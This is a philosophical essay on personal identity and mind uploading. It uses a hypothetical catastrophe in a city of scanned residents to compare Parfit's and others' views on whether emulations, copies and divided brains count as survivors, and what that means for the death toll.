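Whether an apparent memory is real depends partly on what caused it. A climber falls and is knocked unconscious, and a friend later tells him what he shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but his apparent memory comes from the friend's story and not from the experience, so it is not a real memory.

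Parfit distinguishes three versions of the criterion, which differ in how strict they are about causes. Whether group B survives depends on which version we choose.

| Version | Causes it allows | Verdict on group B |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Only the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain | Dead |
| Wide | Any reliable cause | Alive |
| Widest | Any cause | Alive |

The wide and widest versions differ only if the scanning is unreliable. Suppose a damaged scanner produced noise for nearly everyone but, by luck, a perfect record of one man. His emulation is him on the widest version, but on the wide version he died, even though the emulation is as good as one from a reliable scanner.

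Parfit prefers the two broader versions to the narrow one, and supports them with an analogy. A woman who has gone blind receives artificial eyes that send her brain the same signals as natural ones. She has the same visual experiences as before, caused in a new but reliable way by light from the things in front of her. What she has is as good as seeing, both for finding her way about and for enjoying the view, even if we insist that real seeing requires the normal cause. Similarly, an emulation's memories come from the person's life through a scanner, and it is hard to say what is lost in the process.

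The analogy is better evidence that the unusual route does no harm than that the same person is at the end of it. The woman with new eyes is the same woman on any theory of personal identity. The relatives want to know whether the emulation is the same person as the dead man, and someone could agree that its memories are as good as his while denying that they are his.

In the eighteenth century, Bishop Butler raised a related objection to Locke, that we can remember only our own experiences, so memory presupposes identity and cannot explain it. Parfit answers by defining quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the experience may have been somebody else's. If surgeons copied some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, she would quasi-remember things that happened to Paul. Everyone can agree that the emulations have quasi-memories of the dead residents' lives. We can then ask, without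 assuming the answer, whether enough quasi-memory, together with the other links, makes them the residents.

### A further fact

Many people feel that personal identity involves more than physical or psychological continuity. A relative might accept that the emulation has her brother's memories, character and plans, and still ask whether it is really him. On what Parfit calls non-reductionist views, she is asking about a further fact beyond any such continuity. The best-known version holds that each person is or has a soul or pure ego, and that a later person is the same person if and only if the soul or ego is the same. A more modest version does without souls but still treats identity as a further fact.

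The best argument for a further fact concerns pain. If you learn that someone will be in agony tomorrow, it seems that either you will feel it or you won't. Nobody can be partly the person in pain, and no list of memories and neurons seems to settle whether that person will be you.

Gäb develops this thought into what he calls a minimal self, the particular point of view from which someone's experiences are theirs. If a cable linked your brain to his so that all your thoughts mirrored his, you would see what he sees and feel what he feels, but your experiences would still be yours, not his. He infers that the self is not tied to any particular brain, body or set of memories, and that he could have been an eighteenth-century Polynesian fisherman. Nobody knows what such a self is or what it can survive. He still advises a dying person to accept the offer of uploading, since there is nothing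 to lose.

That may be good advice, but the newspaper can't use it to count the dead. Each of the 99,000 people either survived or did not, and every emulation would sincerely claim to be the original either way.

Gäb's own comparison of "I" with "gold" suggests a reason for doubt. He says we can use "I" without knowing what it refers to, just as people talked about gold before anyone knew what it was. But once chemists discovered that gold is an element, we could no longer say that it might have been a compound, however easy that had been to imagine. In the same way, "I" may refer to an organism or a brain. If it does, Gäb could not have been a Polynesian fisherman, even though he can imagine it.

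Parfit argues against a further fact with a series of imaginary operations. In the first, surgeons do nothing, so the patient is still Parfit. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Greta Garbo at age 30, who is not Parfit. Each operation in between replaces a larger share of his cells with cells like hers, so the resulting person is slightly less like Parfit and slightly more like Garbo, in both body and mind. Anyone who thinks there is always an answer to whether the patient is Parfit must believe that, at some point in the series, a few cells and a small change of character make the difference between life and death, though no evidence could ever show where.

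Parfit finds this incredible. He concludes that in the middle cases the question "Will it be me?" is empty. Once we knew which cells and memories remained, we would know everything, just as we may know everything about a refounded club even though there is no answer to whether it is the old club. He admits that there could have been evidence for souls. If a soul carried our psychology, surgeons might have found that replacing much of a brain left the patient's character unchanged until, at some point, it vanished completely. What we know about brains suggests that this would not happen.

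*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that wanting to survive as a machine makes sense only if identity is a further fact, while believing that we can survive that way makes sense only if it isn't. Whether survival is worth wanting without the further fact is a separate question from who survives.

### The patient who outlives her scan

In the second half of Parfit's story, the traveller presses the button and nothing seems to happen. The attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them but damages their hearts, and the traveller has only a few days to live. He talks over a video link to his replica on Mars, who promises to look after his children and finish his book. This is the branch-line case. Parfit thinks the two are clearly different people, since the man on Mars feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself.

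Suppose a hospital in the city had one of these scanners. A patient comes out of it alive, talks to her emulation by phone for three days, and then dies. Surely she has not survived as the emulation, since they were two people talking to each other. But the emulation is exactly as it would have been if the scan had killed her at once. It is hard to see how her being alive for three days in another building could decide who the emulation is.

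The best argument for counting people as dead even when copies of them are running may be that a copy can exist alongside the original. In Chalmers's version, as Goldwater (2021) recounts it in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, a man called Dave has his brain scanned and the brain survives. The digital copy is then presumably not Dave. Killing the biological Dave afterwards cannot turn the copy into him, because that would make identity "unacceptably extrinsic", meaning too dependent on things outside the person.

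A defender of the wide Psychological Criterion can reply that identity is extrinsic in just this way, and that the third condition is included for that reason. The emulation on the phone has a rival, unlike the emulations of group B. Applied strictly, however, the condition has the strange implication that the dying patient in the hospital isn't the woman who entered the scanner either, because the emulation is also continuous with that woman.

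Robert Nozick's theory handles this better. According to Parfit, Nozick holds that a past person is identical to their closest continuer, the later person who has the most continuity with them, provided that the continuity is close enough. The dying patient has the woman's body as well as her mind, so she is the closest continuer and the emulation is somebody else. In group B only the emulation exists, so it is the person who was copied.

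Even Nozick's theory has the odd consequence that the death toll would have been higher if everyone in group B had lived slightly longer. Under the theory, none of the 99,000 people count as dead, because their bodies died immediately after the scan. If their bodies had lived for another three days and then died, all of them would count as dead.

Some people will take this as a refutation. Others will point out that we accept the same thing with clubs. Whether the society that meets on Thursdays is the old chess club may well depend on whether another group of former members meets on Tuesdays. If a person's identity consists only in such relations, perhaps we should expect it to work the same way. A third response is that the woman divided into two successors, neither of them a mere copy. Wiley and Koene (2016) recommend this view in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading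 Over Scan-and-Copy*, though it means giving up the idea that surviving always means being one and the same person as somebody later.

### Replacing a brain slowly

Some people would let surgeons replace their neurons one at a time but would never step into a scanner, because they think gradual replacement preserves the person and scanning only makes a copy. If they are right, everybody in group B is dead, but would have survived if their neurons had been replaced gradually instead.

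Parfit imagines a range of cases in which scientists replace 1%, 50%, 99% or all of someone's cells with exact duplicates. Replacing all of them amounts to teletransportation. The person who wakes up is psychologically the same in every case. It is absurd to think that replacing 1% kills anyone. If replacing 100% does, then either there is a fatal threshold that nobody could discover, or there is no answer to whether the person survives in some of the middle cases.

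Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue for the optimistic view that a person can survive uploading. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. After a hundred months his brain is entirely silicon, and since Dave survived every step, he seems to have survived the whole process. The surgeons could do the same work in hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to believe that he dies when they reach a certain speed. At the limit they replace the whole brain at once. Chalmers concludes that Dave would survive instant uploading too.

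This conclusion is about replacing a brain in place, while the scanners in the city sent their records to computers elsewhere. Wiley and Koene try to show that this difference does not matter. They assume that both methods produce physically identical artificial brains, and then vary the distance. Even the most delicate replacement moves each neuron's work by about 10 to 100 microns, because the new part cannot occupy the same place as the old one. If a move of microns is harmless and a move of light-years is fatal, there must be some distance at which it becomes fatal, or a range in which the patient is partly one person and partly another. They find both ideas absurd, and make the same argument about the speed of replacement. Even gradual replacement would not be very slow, because a surgeon would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second to finish a brain in 100 days.

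Part of their argument is weak. They add up the tiny shifts of billions of neurons, get a total of hundreds or even thousands of kilometres, and ask what difference a few more metres across a room could make. But if 50,000 people in a stadium each take one step, nobody has walked thirty kilometres. Their main point doesn't need the sum, because distance alone seems irrelevant to who somebody is. Someone who flies to Australia is still the same person when they land.

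We also treat the speed of replacement as important when judging whether an ordinary object is still the same one, as Weber points out in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. A tree that loses its leaves and grows new ones is the same tree, but if every cell were swapped in an instant, most of us would say it was a new tree. If a garage replaces a worn part, you get your own car back, but if it discards all the parts and assembles the same model from new ones, you get a different car.

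Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier state causes its own later state. A chair is in the room today largely because it was there yesterday. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and someone later rearranged its matter into the same shape, the result would be a replica, because too little of its present state would come from the statue's own past state. Immanent causation stays high during slow replacement, because most of the old object is still there at every stage to continue the process, but not during instant replacement or scanning.

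Weber's reply seriously weakens the argument from identical results. Two paintings may match atom for atom even though Vermeer painted only one of them, and the difference is in how they were made. So if two methods produce identical brains, it does not follow that both brains belong to the original person.

It is less clear that Weber has escaped the borderline problem. Immanent causation comes in degrees, so we can still ask how much of it a person needs. Weber could say that the border is vague, as it is for trees, and that many harmless differences can add up to a fatal one. Wiley and Koene object that a puzzle about vague borders presupposes two ends that plainly differ, as a heap of sand differs from a single grain, whereas here the dispute is about whether the ends differ at all. Weber's account of the difference will seem sensible to people who already think that scanning kills, but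 it gives others little reason to change their minds.

Parfit challenges this view further with two cases. In both, all his brain cells have a fatal defect, and a surgeon has a healthy duplicate of each part of his brain. In the first, the surgeon operates a hundred times, each time replacing a hundredth of the brain with its duplicate. In the second, the surgeon removes all the old parts before inserting any new ones. Either way, Parfit's skull ends up containing the same new parts in the same places. If only the first method preserves the brain, and we are our brains, then Parfit lives in the first case and dies in the second.

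Parfit compares this to a club of fifty whose rules require forty-nine existing members to be present when a new one joins. If the members resign one at a time and a newcomer replaces each of them, the club continues. If they all resign together, no newcomer can join and the club ends. The order may matter for the club, but Parfit cannot believe that his life depends on the order in which a surgeon removes and inserts parts. He concludes that either he is not his brain or identity is not what matters.

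The preference for the slow method is therefore consistent but fits only some theories. It suits someone who thinks that a person is a particular object, such as a brain, and that this object can survive having all its parts replaced, even by silicon. On the wide Psychological Criterion, the person survives either method. On animalism, a patient may live for years with an artificial brain, but if the organism dies and only the artificial brain keeps running, it is doubtful that the animal has survived.

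Suppose 10,000 members of group B had completed the slow treatment years before the catastrophe, and their silicon brains were not damaged by it. A believer in the slow method could count these people as survivors and put the toll at 989,000. In the city as described, nobody had the treatment, so this view gives the same toll as the other bodily views.

### What a fax can carry

As a child, Goldwater could not understand how his father's fax machine sent a piece of paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. The explanation is that the machine never sent the paper. It sent instructions, and a machine at the other end used them to mark another sheet. Goldwater builds an argument on this:

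1. To transmit something, as a fax or an upload does, is to send information from which the receiver makes another instance.
2. Only information can travel in this way. Sheets of paper and other material objects cannot.
3. So a person can survive by transmission only if a person is something like information.
4. Information is abstract and can have many instances at once. No copy of a novel is a forgery of the novel, although there can be forgeries of a painting.
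5. So if one emulation of a dead resident is that resident, any other copy would have an equal claim, even if the original were still alive.

Goldwater thinks that the main theories of identity are incompatible with this, because on those theories a person is a particular thing, not something that can have many instances. Even Locke's followers have a problem, because they speak of memories transferring from one body to another, and "transferring" covers two different processes. A brain transplant moves memories along with the tissue that holds them, while a scan reproduces their content, as a fax reproduces a letter. Examples of transplants therefore don't support the claim that a person survives as a scanned copy.

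He also argues that Chalmers's slow replacement isn't uploading at all, just as replacing the fibres of a sheet of paper one by one isn't faxing it. Surviving the replacement of parts therefore gives us no reason to expect to survive transmission. This seems right as a criticism of the step from Dave's silicon brain to a copy on a distant machine, a step Wiley and Koene tried to support with their argument about distance.

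The best reply relies on the condition that there be no rival, which Goldwater sets aside in a footnote. A defender of the wide Psychological Criterion can say that only information travels down the wire, not the person. That information causes a later stage of a life that is psychologically continuous with the earlier stage, and because no rival exists, the two stages belong to one person. The person is a particular thing throughout, with an unusual episode in the middle of their history. If the computer had started two emulations, they would have had equal claims to be the person, but neither would have been, because each would have had a rival.

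Goldwater answers part of this. On one theory of time, any collection of stages makes up an object, including the early stages of a trout followed by the late stages of a turkey. Its existence doesn't mean that a trout ever turned into a turkey. Likewise, the existence of an object made of a woman's life followed by an emulation's doesn't mean that she became the emulation. The defender can reply that the turkey inherits nothing from the trout, while the emulation has the woman's memories, intentions and character because she had them. On the defender's view, this psychological continuity determines which collections of stages are people.

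So the transmission argument does not refute the wide criterion, but it shows that anyone who thinks the emulations are the residents must make a choice. They must either let identity depend on the absence of rivals, with the strange results in the hospital, or accept that a person can have many instances.

Some philosophers accept the second option. Mark Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading loses the token but saves the type, and that saving the type may be worth the loss. Wiley and Koene also compare a person to a book or a song. Parfit objected that we love people, and that loving a type would be inappropriate. Goldwater replies that people do love symphonies, and not only particular performances of them. Olson complains that abstract objects never do anything, and Goldwater answers that the bodies that instantiate them can act for them. He doesn't claim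 that these replies are decisive, and the comparison is somewhat strained, since a symphony can't miss its children as a person can.

### Four tolls for the city

The theories give four basic answers to how many people the catastrophe killed.

| What it takes to survive | Who survives | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| The living body or brain | A | 999,000 |
| A living body or a running successor | A and B | 900,000 |
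| A complete archive is also enough | A, B and C | 400,000 |
| Any record is enough | A, B, C and D | 200,000 |

Animalists, defenders of the narrow Psychological Criterion and those who think survival requires the same living brain all count 999,000 dead. The wide and widest versions of the criterion lead most naturally to 900,000, because they require a later person who is continuous with the earlier one, and nobody is running group C's archives on the evening of the catastrophe.

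However, it is hard to stop at 900,000. Parfit's traveller spent three minutes as a radio signal. If he survived the trip, it seems wrong to say he was dead for those three minutes, and an archive is much like a signal that takes longer to arrive. Someone who thinks teletransportation is a way to travel therefore has a reason to say group C are still travelling, at least if somebody will eventually run their archives. Those who compare a person to a novel can reach 400,000 more directly, since a novel still exists when nobody is reading it.

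The lowest figure also includes group D. Each of these people walked away from the scanner, so their situation is the branch-line case, except that the interval is a decade instead of a few days. An old backup might preserve a person as an early draft preserves a novel, but anyone who thinks that the hospital patient died, even though her emulation worked perfectly, will find it hard to say that group D survived.

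## Whether survival can matter without identity

The highest of these tolls, 999,000, includes all 99,000 people in group B. Relatives who accept it would normally conclude that something terrible has happened to each person in that group. Parfit thought this doesn't follow, because nearly everything that makes us want to survive can continue even when a person ceases to exist.

In 1971 Parfit attacked two common beliefs. One is that a question like "Will it be me?" must always have an answer. The other is that we need this answer to settle important matters, such as whether someone has survived or is responsible for an earlier act. His best-known argument against the second belief uses fission, in which one person divides into two or more successors, each continuous with the original.

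### Dividing a brain

Surgeons separate the two halves of your brain and put each half into the empty skull of a body just like yours. Two people wake up, both with your character and both seeming to remember your life. Parfit assumes that each half can support a normal mind. That may already be true of some people, and for the rest he imagines that technology has made it true. His argument in *The Unimportance of Identity* then runs roughly as follows:

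1. You could survive with half your brain. Some people have lost the use of half of theirs through a stroke or an injury, with little psychological change.
2. You could survive having your brain moved to another body. So if surgeons destroyed one half and transplanted the other, the person who woke up would be you.
3. If both transplants succeed, there are two people afterwards. You can't be both of them, because one person can't be identical with two.
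4. You can't be just one of them either, because you are related to both in the same way and nothing could make you one rather than the other.
5. Your relation to each of them is exactly what it would have been if the other transplant had failed.
6. If the other transplant had failed, that relation would have contained everything that matters in survival, since you would simply have survived.
7. Whether a relation contains what matters depends on the relation itself, and not on whether somebody else wakes up down the corridor.
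8. So if both transplants succeed, you keep everything that matters, although you are identical with neither person. Identity is therefore not what matters.

Parfit uses "what matters" to mean whatever gives us a reason for our special concern about our own future. He answers anyone who thinks that dividing is as bad as dying with "Two does not equal zero" (quoted in Kent 2019, *Replication Ethics*).

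An analogy makes the conclusion easier to accept. Parfit imagines a community in which every child is a twin and losing a twin causes psychological damage, so people believe that having a twin is very important. One year some mothers give birth to triplets. Strictly speaking, none of these children has a twin, but it would be silly for the parents to despair, since each child has two siblings instead of one. What mattered was having at least one sibling. Similarly, Parfit thinks what matters is that at least one future person will be suitably related to you. If there is only one such person, we call that person "you".

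The suitable relation is what Parfit calls relation R, which is psychological continuity and connectedness with the right kind of cause. He thinks any cause is of the right kind. The fission argument does not depend on that claim, and many people accept the argument but reject the claim.

### Empty questions

Parfit had already called the question "Will it be me?" empty in the middle cases between himself and Greta Garbo, because once the other facts are known, there is nothing more to find out. He illustrates this with a trip across the English Channel. He knows that he will be seasick, as he always is, and wonders whether the feeling counts as pain. The crossing will feel the same whatever he decides. By contrast, a patient who asks a doctor whether a treatment will hurt doesn't know what is going to happen.

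Parfit thinks that once we know all the physical and psychological facts, questions about identity are empty, like the one about seasickness. Usually we don't know all those facts. Someone who asks a surgeon "Am I about to die?" wants to know whether her brain will go on working, and that is not an empty question. Nor is the question of whether a creature feels anything. Parfit cannot believe that "it is in great pain" and "it feels nothing" could be two descriptions of the same facts about an insect that wriggles after an injury.

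The relatives of group B therefore have two kinds of question. Whether the emulations are conscious is a real question about what is happening inside the computers. If they are conscious, and everyone agrees about how the scanner worked and what the emulations remember, whether they are really the dead residents may only be a question about which words to use.

An empty question can still have better and worse answers. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) holds that our concept of a person doesn't settle what happens to someone who divides. If we want to choose a description, he thinks the best one is that the original is neither successor, since any other would be arbitrary or distort the concept. But he adds that this is the best description only for people who already accept that identity isn't what matters, because it will suggest to anyone else that dividing is as bad as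 dying. A headline that counts group B among the dead has the same problem, since most readers will take it to mean that these people lost everything.

### Are two successors better than one?

If dividing into two successors is not as bad as dying, it might be better than ordinary survival. Parfit noted that his two successors would together live twice as many years as he had left, and said this could be a reason to prefer division. He still concluded that division is about as good as ordinary survival, slightly better for some people and slightly worse for others. Kent remarks that Parfit never explained why the extra years matter so little.

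Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?* (2022) that two successors with good lives are better for you than one. They name the successors after the half of the brain each receives, and compare five outcomes in which every year of life is equally good.

| Outcome | Lefty lives for | Righty lives for |
|---|---|---|
| Double Success | 40 years | 40 years |
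| One-and-a-Half Success | 40 years | 20 years |
| Single Success | 40 years | – |
| Half Success | – | 20 years |
| Double Failure | – | – |

Single Success and Half Success are both better for you than Double Failure, because you survive in each of them. So it is good for you to be related to Lefty, and also to Righty, in the way you are related to the survivor in those cases, even if Righty has only 20 years to live.

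One-and-a-Half Success is at least as good for you as Single Success, because Lefty's life is the same in both and you have an additional relation to Righty, which is good for you. Double Success is better than One-and-a-Half Success, because it has the same two people and Righty gets another 20 years, while Lefty is no worse off. Double Success is therefore better for you than Single Success.

This argument assumes that what matters is intrinsic, meaning that the value of your relation to Lefty depends only on you, Lefty, and how the two of you are related. Parfit used the same premise to show that a second successor doesn't take away what the first one gives you. Gustafsson and Kosonen add that the second successor also gives you something.

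Their result refutes what they call the Prudential Average View, which treats division as a fair lottery between becoming Lefty and becoming Righty. This natural view values Single Success at 40 years and One-and-a-Half Success at only 30, so it has the odd consequence that it would be worse for you if Righty also woke up and had 20 happy years.

Gustafsson and Kosonen do not claim that Double Success is twice as good. If we added up the successors' welfare, enough successors with lives barely worth living would be better for you than one with a wonderful life. Their view allows that no number of mediocre lives can equal a very good one. They also note that their result makes uploading more attractive, since a digital person could divide easily and often. If the successors' welfare is added up, the value of uploading could become enormous.

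If Gustafsson and Kosonen are right, and if emulations preserve what matters, then a catastrophe in the city that destroyed a woman's body and left two happy emulations of her would be better for her than no catastrophe, other things being equal. They rarely would be equal, since the two emulations would have to share one house and one husband. The consequence is still strange, and some people will think that the argument must contain a mistake. The most likely one is the assumption that a scan can preserve what matters as half a brain does.

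### Ross's torture cases

In *Divided we fall*, Ross (2014) argues that we can't accommodate fission without giving up some basic ethical intuitions, whatever we believe about identity. *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* (Noonan 2023) sets out Ross's cases and tries to answer them.

Clive has known nothing but torture. He can choose an operation that keeps the left half of his brain and replaces the right half with a duplicate, after which he will suffer for ten more years. Or he can divide, and then Lefty will suffer for ten years and Righty for nine. Clive has no important reason to choose division, because it adds a person who suffers for nine years and doesn't reduce anyone else's suffering. The Prudential Average View gets this case wrong too, because it favours division for lowering the average from ten years of suffering to nine and a half.

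Ross then introduces a coin toss. If Clive doesn't divide, the coin decides which half of his brain the surgeons keep, and he is tortured for ten years either way. If he divides, the coin decides which successor is tortured for ten years and which for nine. Some philosophers say that nobody ceases to exist in fission, partly so that they can keep believing that identity matters. Ross argues that, on their view, Clive can expect nine and a half years of torture if he divides and ten if he doesn't. Self-interest would then give him an important reason to divide, even though dividing leads to nineteen years of torture in total rather than ten.

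Noonan replies on behalf of Multiple Occupancy, the view that people who will separate at a fission were distinct all along and shared one body until then. On this view, if Clive is going to divide, two people already share his body, and both know that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine. Neither can pick himself out by thinking "I", so neither can wonder which of the two he will turn out to be. Neither therefore expects nine and a half years of suffering, and Ross's reason to divide disappears.

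A second argument is about whether Lefty has reason to be glad of the division afterwards. Suppose that Lefty suffers for nine years and Righty for ten, and that if Clive hadn't divided, the surgeons would have kept only the right half and the one survivor would have suffered for ten years. Ross thinks that even Lefty has no important reason to be glad, since the division only added nine years of torture to the world. Noonan disagrees. God might see no reason to prefer the division, but Lefty can now think about himself in particular and say that he would have been the one who suffered for ten years.

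This defence seems to work for anyone who already accepts Multiple Occupancy. But that view implies that the number of people in a room today can depend on an operation next week, and Noonan acknowledges that many philosophers find the metaphysics hard to accept.

Ross also argues that Parfit's view has counterintuitive results of its own in some cases of fission and fusion, and Noonan doesn't dispute this. Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss one such case, a series of divisions in which everybody ends up worse off than they could have been, but they don't think it is decisive. Once Lefty and Righty are separate, neither has a self-interested reason to care about the other's future, so they may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for himself and both do worse as a result. For example, two emulations of one woman might spend her savings suing each other for her house. Gustafsson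 and Kosonen think any plausible view will have this problem.

### Defending identity

Mark Johnston accepts that your relation to each successor contains what matters, but denies that this shows identity is unimportant. He argues that only a case in which you were definitely neither successor could show that, and that here it is indeterminate whether you are either. Parfit finds this hard to believe. He asks why, if being definitely dead would matter so much, it would not matter that you were no longer definitely alive.

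Parfit and Johnston also disagree about a more general argument. Parfit thinks that being the same person over time just consists in other facts, such as facts about the person's brain and memories. If so, he says, only those other facts can matter in themselves. Johnston replies that those facts may be trivial on their own and still matter because together they make up somebody's survival.

Parfit tests this on people with brain damage who will never be conscious again but whose hearts are still beating. Such a person is alive, but most of us would say that her continued heartbeat does nothing for her. By Johnston's reasoning, we could reply that it is good to be alive, and that her heartbeat is good because it keeps her alive. Parfit thinks this gives more weight to the word "alive" than to what is happening to her.

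Johnston objects that, by the same reasoning, if all facts consist in facts about particles, and facts about particles don't matter, then nothing matters. Parfit answers that his argument relies on a closer connection between facts. If you knew all about someone's brain and memories and understood the word "person", you could work out whether she had survived, but not in the same way from the positions of the particles.

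Animalists and others who identify us with our bodies may say that the divided brain is not a problem for them, because they don't think people go where their brains go. Parfit offers them a different case, in which he is partly paralysed and his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. When the twin's brain stops working, surgeons can graft Parfit's head onto the twin's healthy body. If people are their bodies, the man who wakes up is the twin, who wrongly believes he is Parfit. Parfit thinks he should still accept the operation. The man who wakes up will have Parfit's brain and memories and will be able to walk, and it is hard to see why it should matter whose heart and lungs supply the blood.

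Parfit's arguments assume that identity involves no further fact, and Kent suggests some caution about that assumption. Before genetics, a sensible person might have said that being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as one. The discovery of DNA then revealed a further fact about fatherhood that many people care about. A future science of consciousness might likewise reveal a further fact about personal identity, such as that a person can have only one true successor, or that an emulation is never one.

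A different worry is that Parfit is right about identity, but relation R doesn't matter as much as we thought identity did. Parfit separates several kinds of concern about the future. We want our projects to succeed. We care about our future selves somewhat as we care about relatives and friends. Most of us also look forward to our own experiences, or dread them, in a way that we can't with anyone else's. An emulation could clearly satisfy the first kind of concern, for example by finishing a book, and it could attract the second. The third is more doubtful, since Parfit thought one could reasonably claim or deny that relation R justifies it.

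Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, thinks relation R probably matters even without identity. If there is no further fact about identity, ordinary survival was never more than relation R, and we have always looked forward to tomorrow on that basis. Otherwise, someone new replaces each of us from moment to moment, and shooting a person would only prevent a similar one from coming into existence. Chappell admits this doesn't prove the point. But anyone who says relation R is worthless to group B should explain why it is worth so much to the 1,000 people in group A.

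### From half a brain to a scan

The obvious answer is that group A still have their brains. The most serious difficulty in applying the fission argument to the city is that each successor in the argument has half of the original brain, while nobody in group B has any part of their original brain.

Parfit concedes that the case of division shows that what matters can exist without identity, but neither requires nor supports the claim that relation R matters whatever its cause. Someone could accept the whole argument from division and still insist that R have its normal cause, a surviving brain. Peter Unger holds an even stricter view, that all that matters is the survival of enough of the brain to support minimal psychological functioning. On his view, group B lost everything that matters, but a patient who kept her brain and forgot her whole life would not have.

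The argument is easy to adapt to scans. The machine in Parfit's Mars story could send its data to two places, where two replicas would wake up. Kent finds this cleaner than brain surgery because he doubts that half a brain could ever fully carry a person's psychology, although scanning involves large assumptions too. The scanning version can persuade people who already agree that one replica would be as good as survival that a second wouldn't spoil this. But it can't persuade Unger, who doesn't accept that even one replica would be as good.

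So the case for scans has to rest on something else. In Chappell's summary, Parfit reasons that we don't mind losing a kidney if we get another that works as well, and that we would mind losing our brain only because it carries our psychology. If a sufficiently similar duplicate carried it equally well, we would have no reason to insist on the original. Parfit could therefore write that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival".

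The argument about scans is reasonable, but it is weaker than the one about fission, which starts from a case where nearly everyone agrees that you survive. The scan argument depends on a direct judgment about whether keeping the same brain matters in itself, and people who think carefully about this disagree. Someone who finds Parfit convincing on fission could sensibly be much less sure about group B.

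### What group B lost

If Parfit is right about scans as well, we can grant that 999,000 people died and still deny that most of group B lost much of what makes death bad. Parfit describes his own future death as two facts. After a certain time, no experiences will be directly related to his brain, and none will be connected in certain ways to his present experiences. For group B only the first is true, because emulations are continuing with their plans and remember this morning's breakfast.

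This changes the size of the loss. If every resident had forty good years left, then on Broome's measure the 999,000 people who died lost 39.96 million years between them. A woman in group B lost as much as a man in group E, because the years her emulation lives belong to somebody else's life. For Parfit, it matters much less whose years they are than whether anyone continuous with the dead will live them. If the emulations in group B have forty good years each, they will live 3.96 million of the missing years, leaving a loss of 36 million years.

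If someone later runs all of group C's archives, and each of those emulations also has its forty years, the loss falls to 16 million. On Parfit's view, we need not decide whether this would bring the dead back or create new people exactly like them.

Group B would still have lost something. A dancer, for example, might miss her body more than an accountant would. Many emulations will also be grieving for people who left no record, but so will bodily survivors, and their grief doesn't mean that they have died.

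### What the number of deaths is still for

The number of deaths is a fairly good guide to how many people lost everything in an ordinary earthquake, but in the city it is a poor one and can be too high or too low. A survivor in group A who will never regain consciousness counts as alive, although she may have lost everything that the emulations kept.

The number of dead may matter more for judging whoever caused the catastrophe. Suppose it was an attack. If killing is wrong because of what it takes from the victim, then what the attacker did to group B was less bad than what he did to group E. If killing a person is wrong in itself, we need to know how many he killed, and the emulations don't reduce that number. Parfit was suspicious of giving the word "kill" so much force, but many people give it that force.

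Noonan calls it a platitude of ordinary ethics that only the person who did a wrong deserves to be punished for it. If the emulation of an embezzler in group B is a new person, it has done nothing wrong. Noonan imagines a society in which people can divide whenever they like and don't care about identity for its own sake. Criminals there could avoid punishment by dividing, so the rule would lose its point. The city's courts would have the same problem if embezzlers could escape punishment by having themselves scanned.

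Some moral theories may also need a definite number of persons. Suikkanen writes in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that Parfit later defended contractualism and rule-consequentialism, which seem to rely on the determinate identity that he had earlier said we sometimes lack. Kowalczyk (2020) argues instead, in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, that identity is unimportant in morality as well as in self-interest, with consequences for population ethics. *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* uses fission as an objection to theories that give special weight to particular people.

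Finally, someone has to decide what happens to wills, marriages and pensions. Parfit accepts that the law may need an answer even where the facts don't determine one. He says we might decide that an audio system is still the same one if its new components cost less than half its original price. A registrar could similarly rule that an emulation keeps the original person's property and marriage, or that it doesn't. Two cities with identical scans and emulations might then publish death tolls that differ by 99,000 because their registrars ruled differently.

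## How many people there are when one mind has many copies

A registrar's ruling would make an even bigger difference on the server, where a hundred people each had 10,000 running copies until an accident destroyed all but one copy of each person. If a person is a type, or pattern, all hundred are still running and nobody died. If a person is a token, or one instance of the pattern, the accident killed 999,900 people, slightly more than the highest toll for the city.

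### A person as a type

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, thinks both descriptions are right, because "the same person" can mean the same type or the same token. He developed this view in reply to the objection that a thousand copies of him would be distinct from one another, so they couldn't all be him. Walker tests the objection on *Hamlet*. If it is about tokens, it implies that the play perished with Shakespeare's manuscript, but we can still read it. If it is about types, the copies are not distinct, because two people who bought *Hamlet* in different bookshops are reading the same play. He concludes that the objection fails for plays, and that anyone who thinks it succeeds for persons is already assuming that only tokens matter.

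None of this shows that saving the type is worth anything to the person, so Walker uses a thought experiment to argue that it is. Aliens tell you that within twelve hours you will have a stroke that destroys many of your memories and damages your intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can build a replica of you with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of the two bodies survives. You must choose which one for purely selfish reasons, and you would rather live with the effects of the stroke than die. Most people Walker asked chose the replica, and he thinks this makes sense only if they expected to survive as the replica. He compares it to choosing between a lost Shakespeare play in the author's own hand, with the last two pages missing, and an assistant's complete copy.

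Walker accepts that the original token dies and that we may regret the loss, though perhaps less if the token is new. He would be more upset if someone stole the copy of *Hamlet* he had owned since his student days than one he had bought the day before. Similarly, he thinks that if we learned that aliens had been replacing our bodies with exact replicas every night, we would still treat our children and our driving licences as our own.

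The comparison with a play leaves out the future experiences that each emulation on the server would have had. A burned copy of *Hamlet* had none to lose. On Broome's measure, every destroyed emulation lost the rest of its life, even though one copy is still running. Chalmers would still be dead if someone killed him and spared his exact twin, and each destroyed copy seems to be in the same position.

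Parfit's relation R doesn't help the destroyed copies either. An emulation in group B remembers breakfast because the resident ate it. The surviving copy on the server may have the same memories of this morning as the destroyed ones, but they come from its own morning, and it would have them even if the others had never run. It continues the life that all the copies shared before the scan, but nothing that the others did afterwards.

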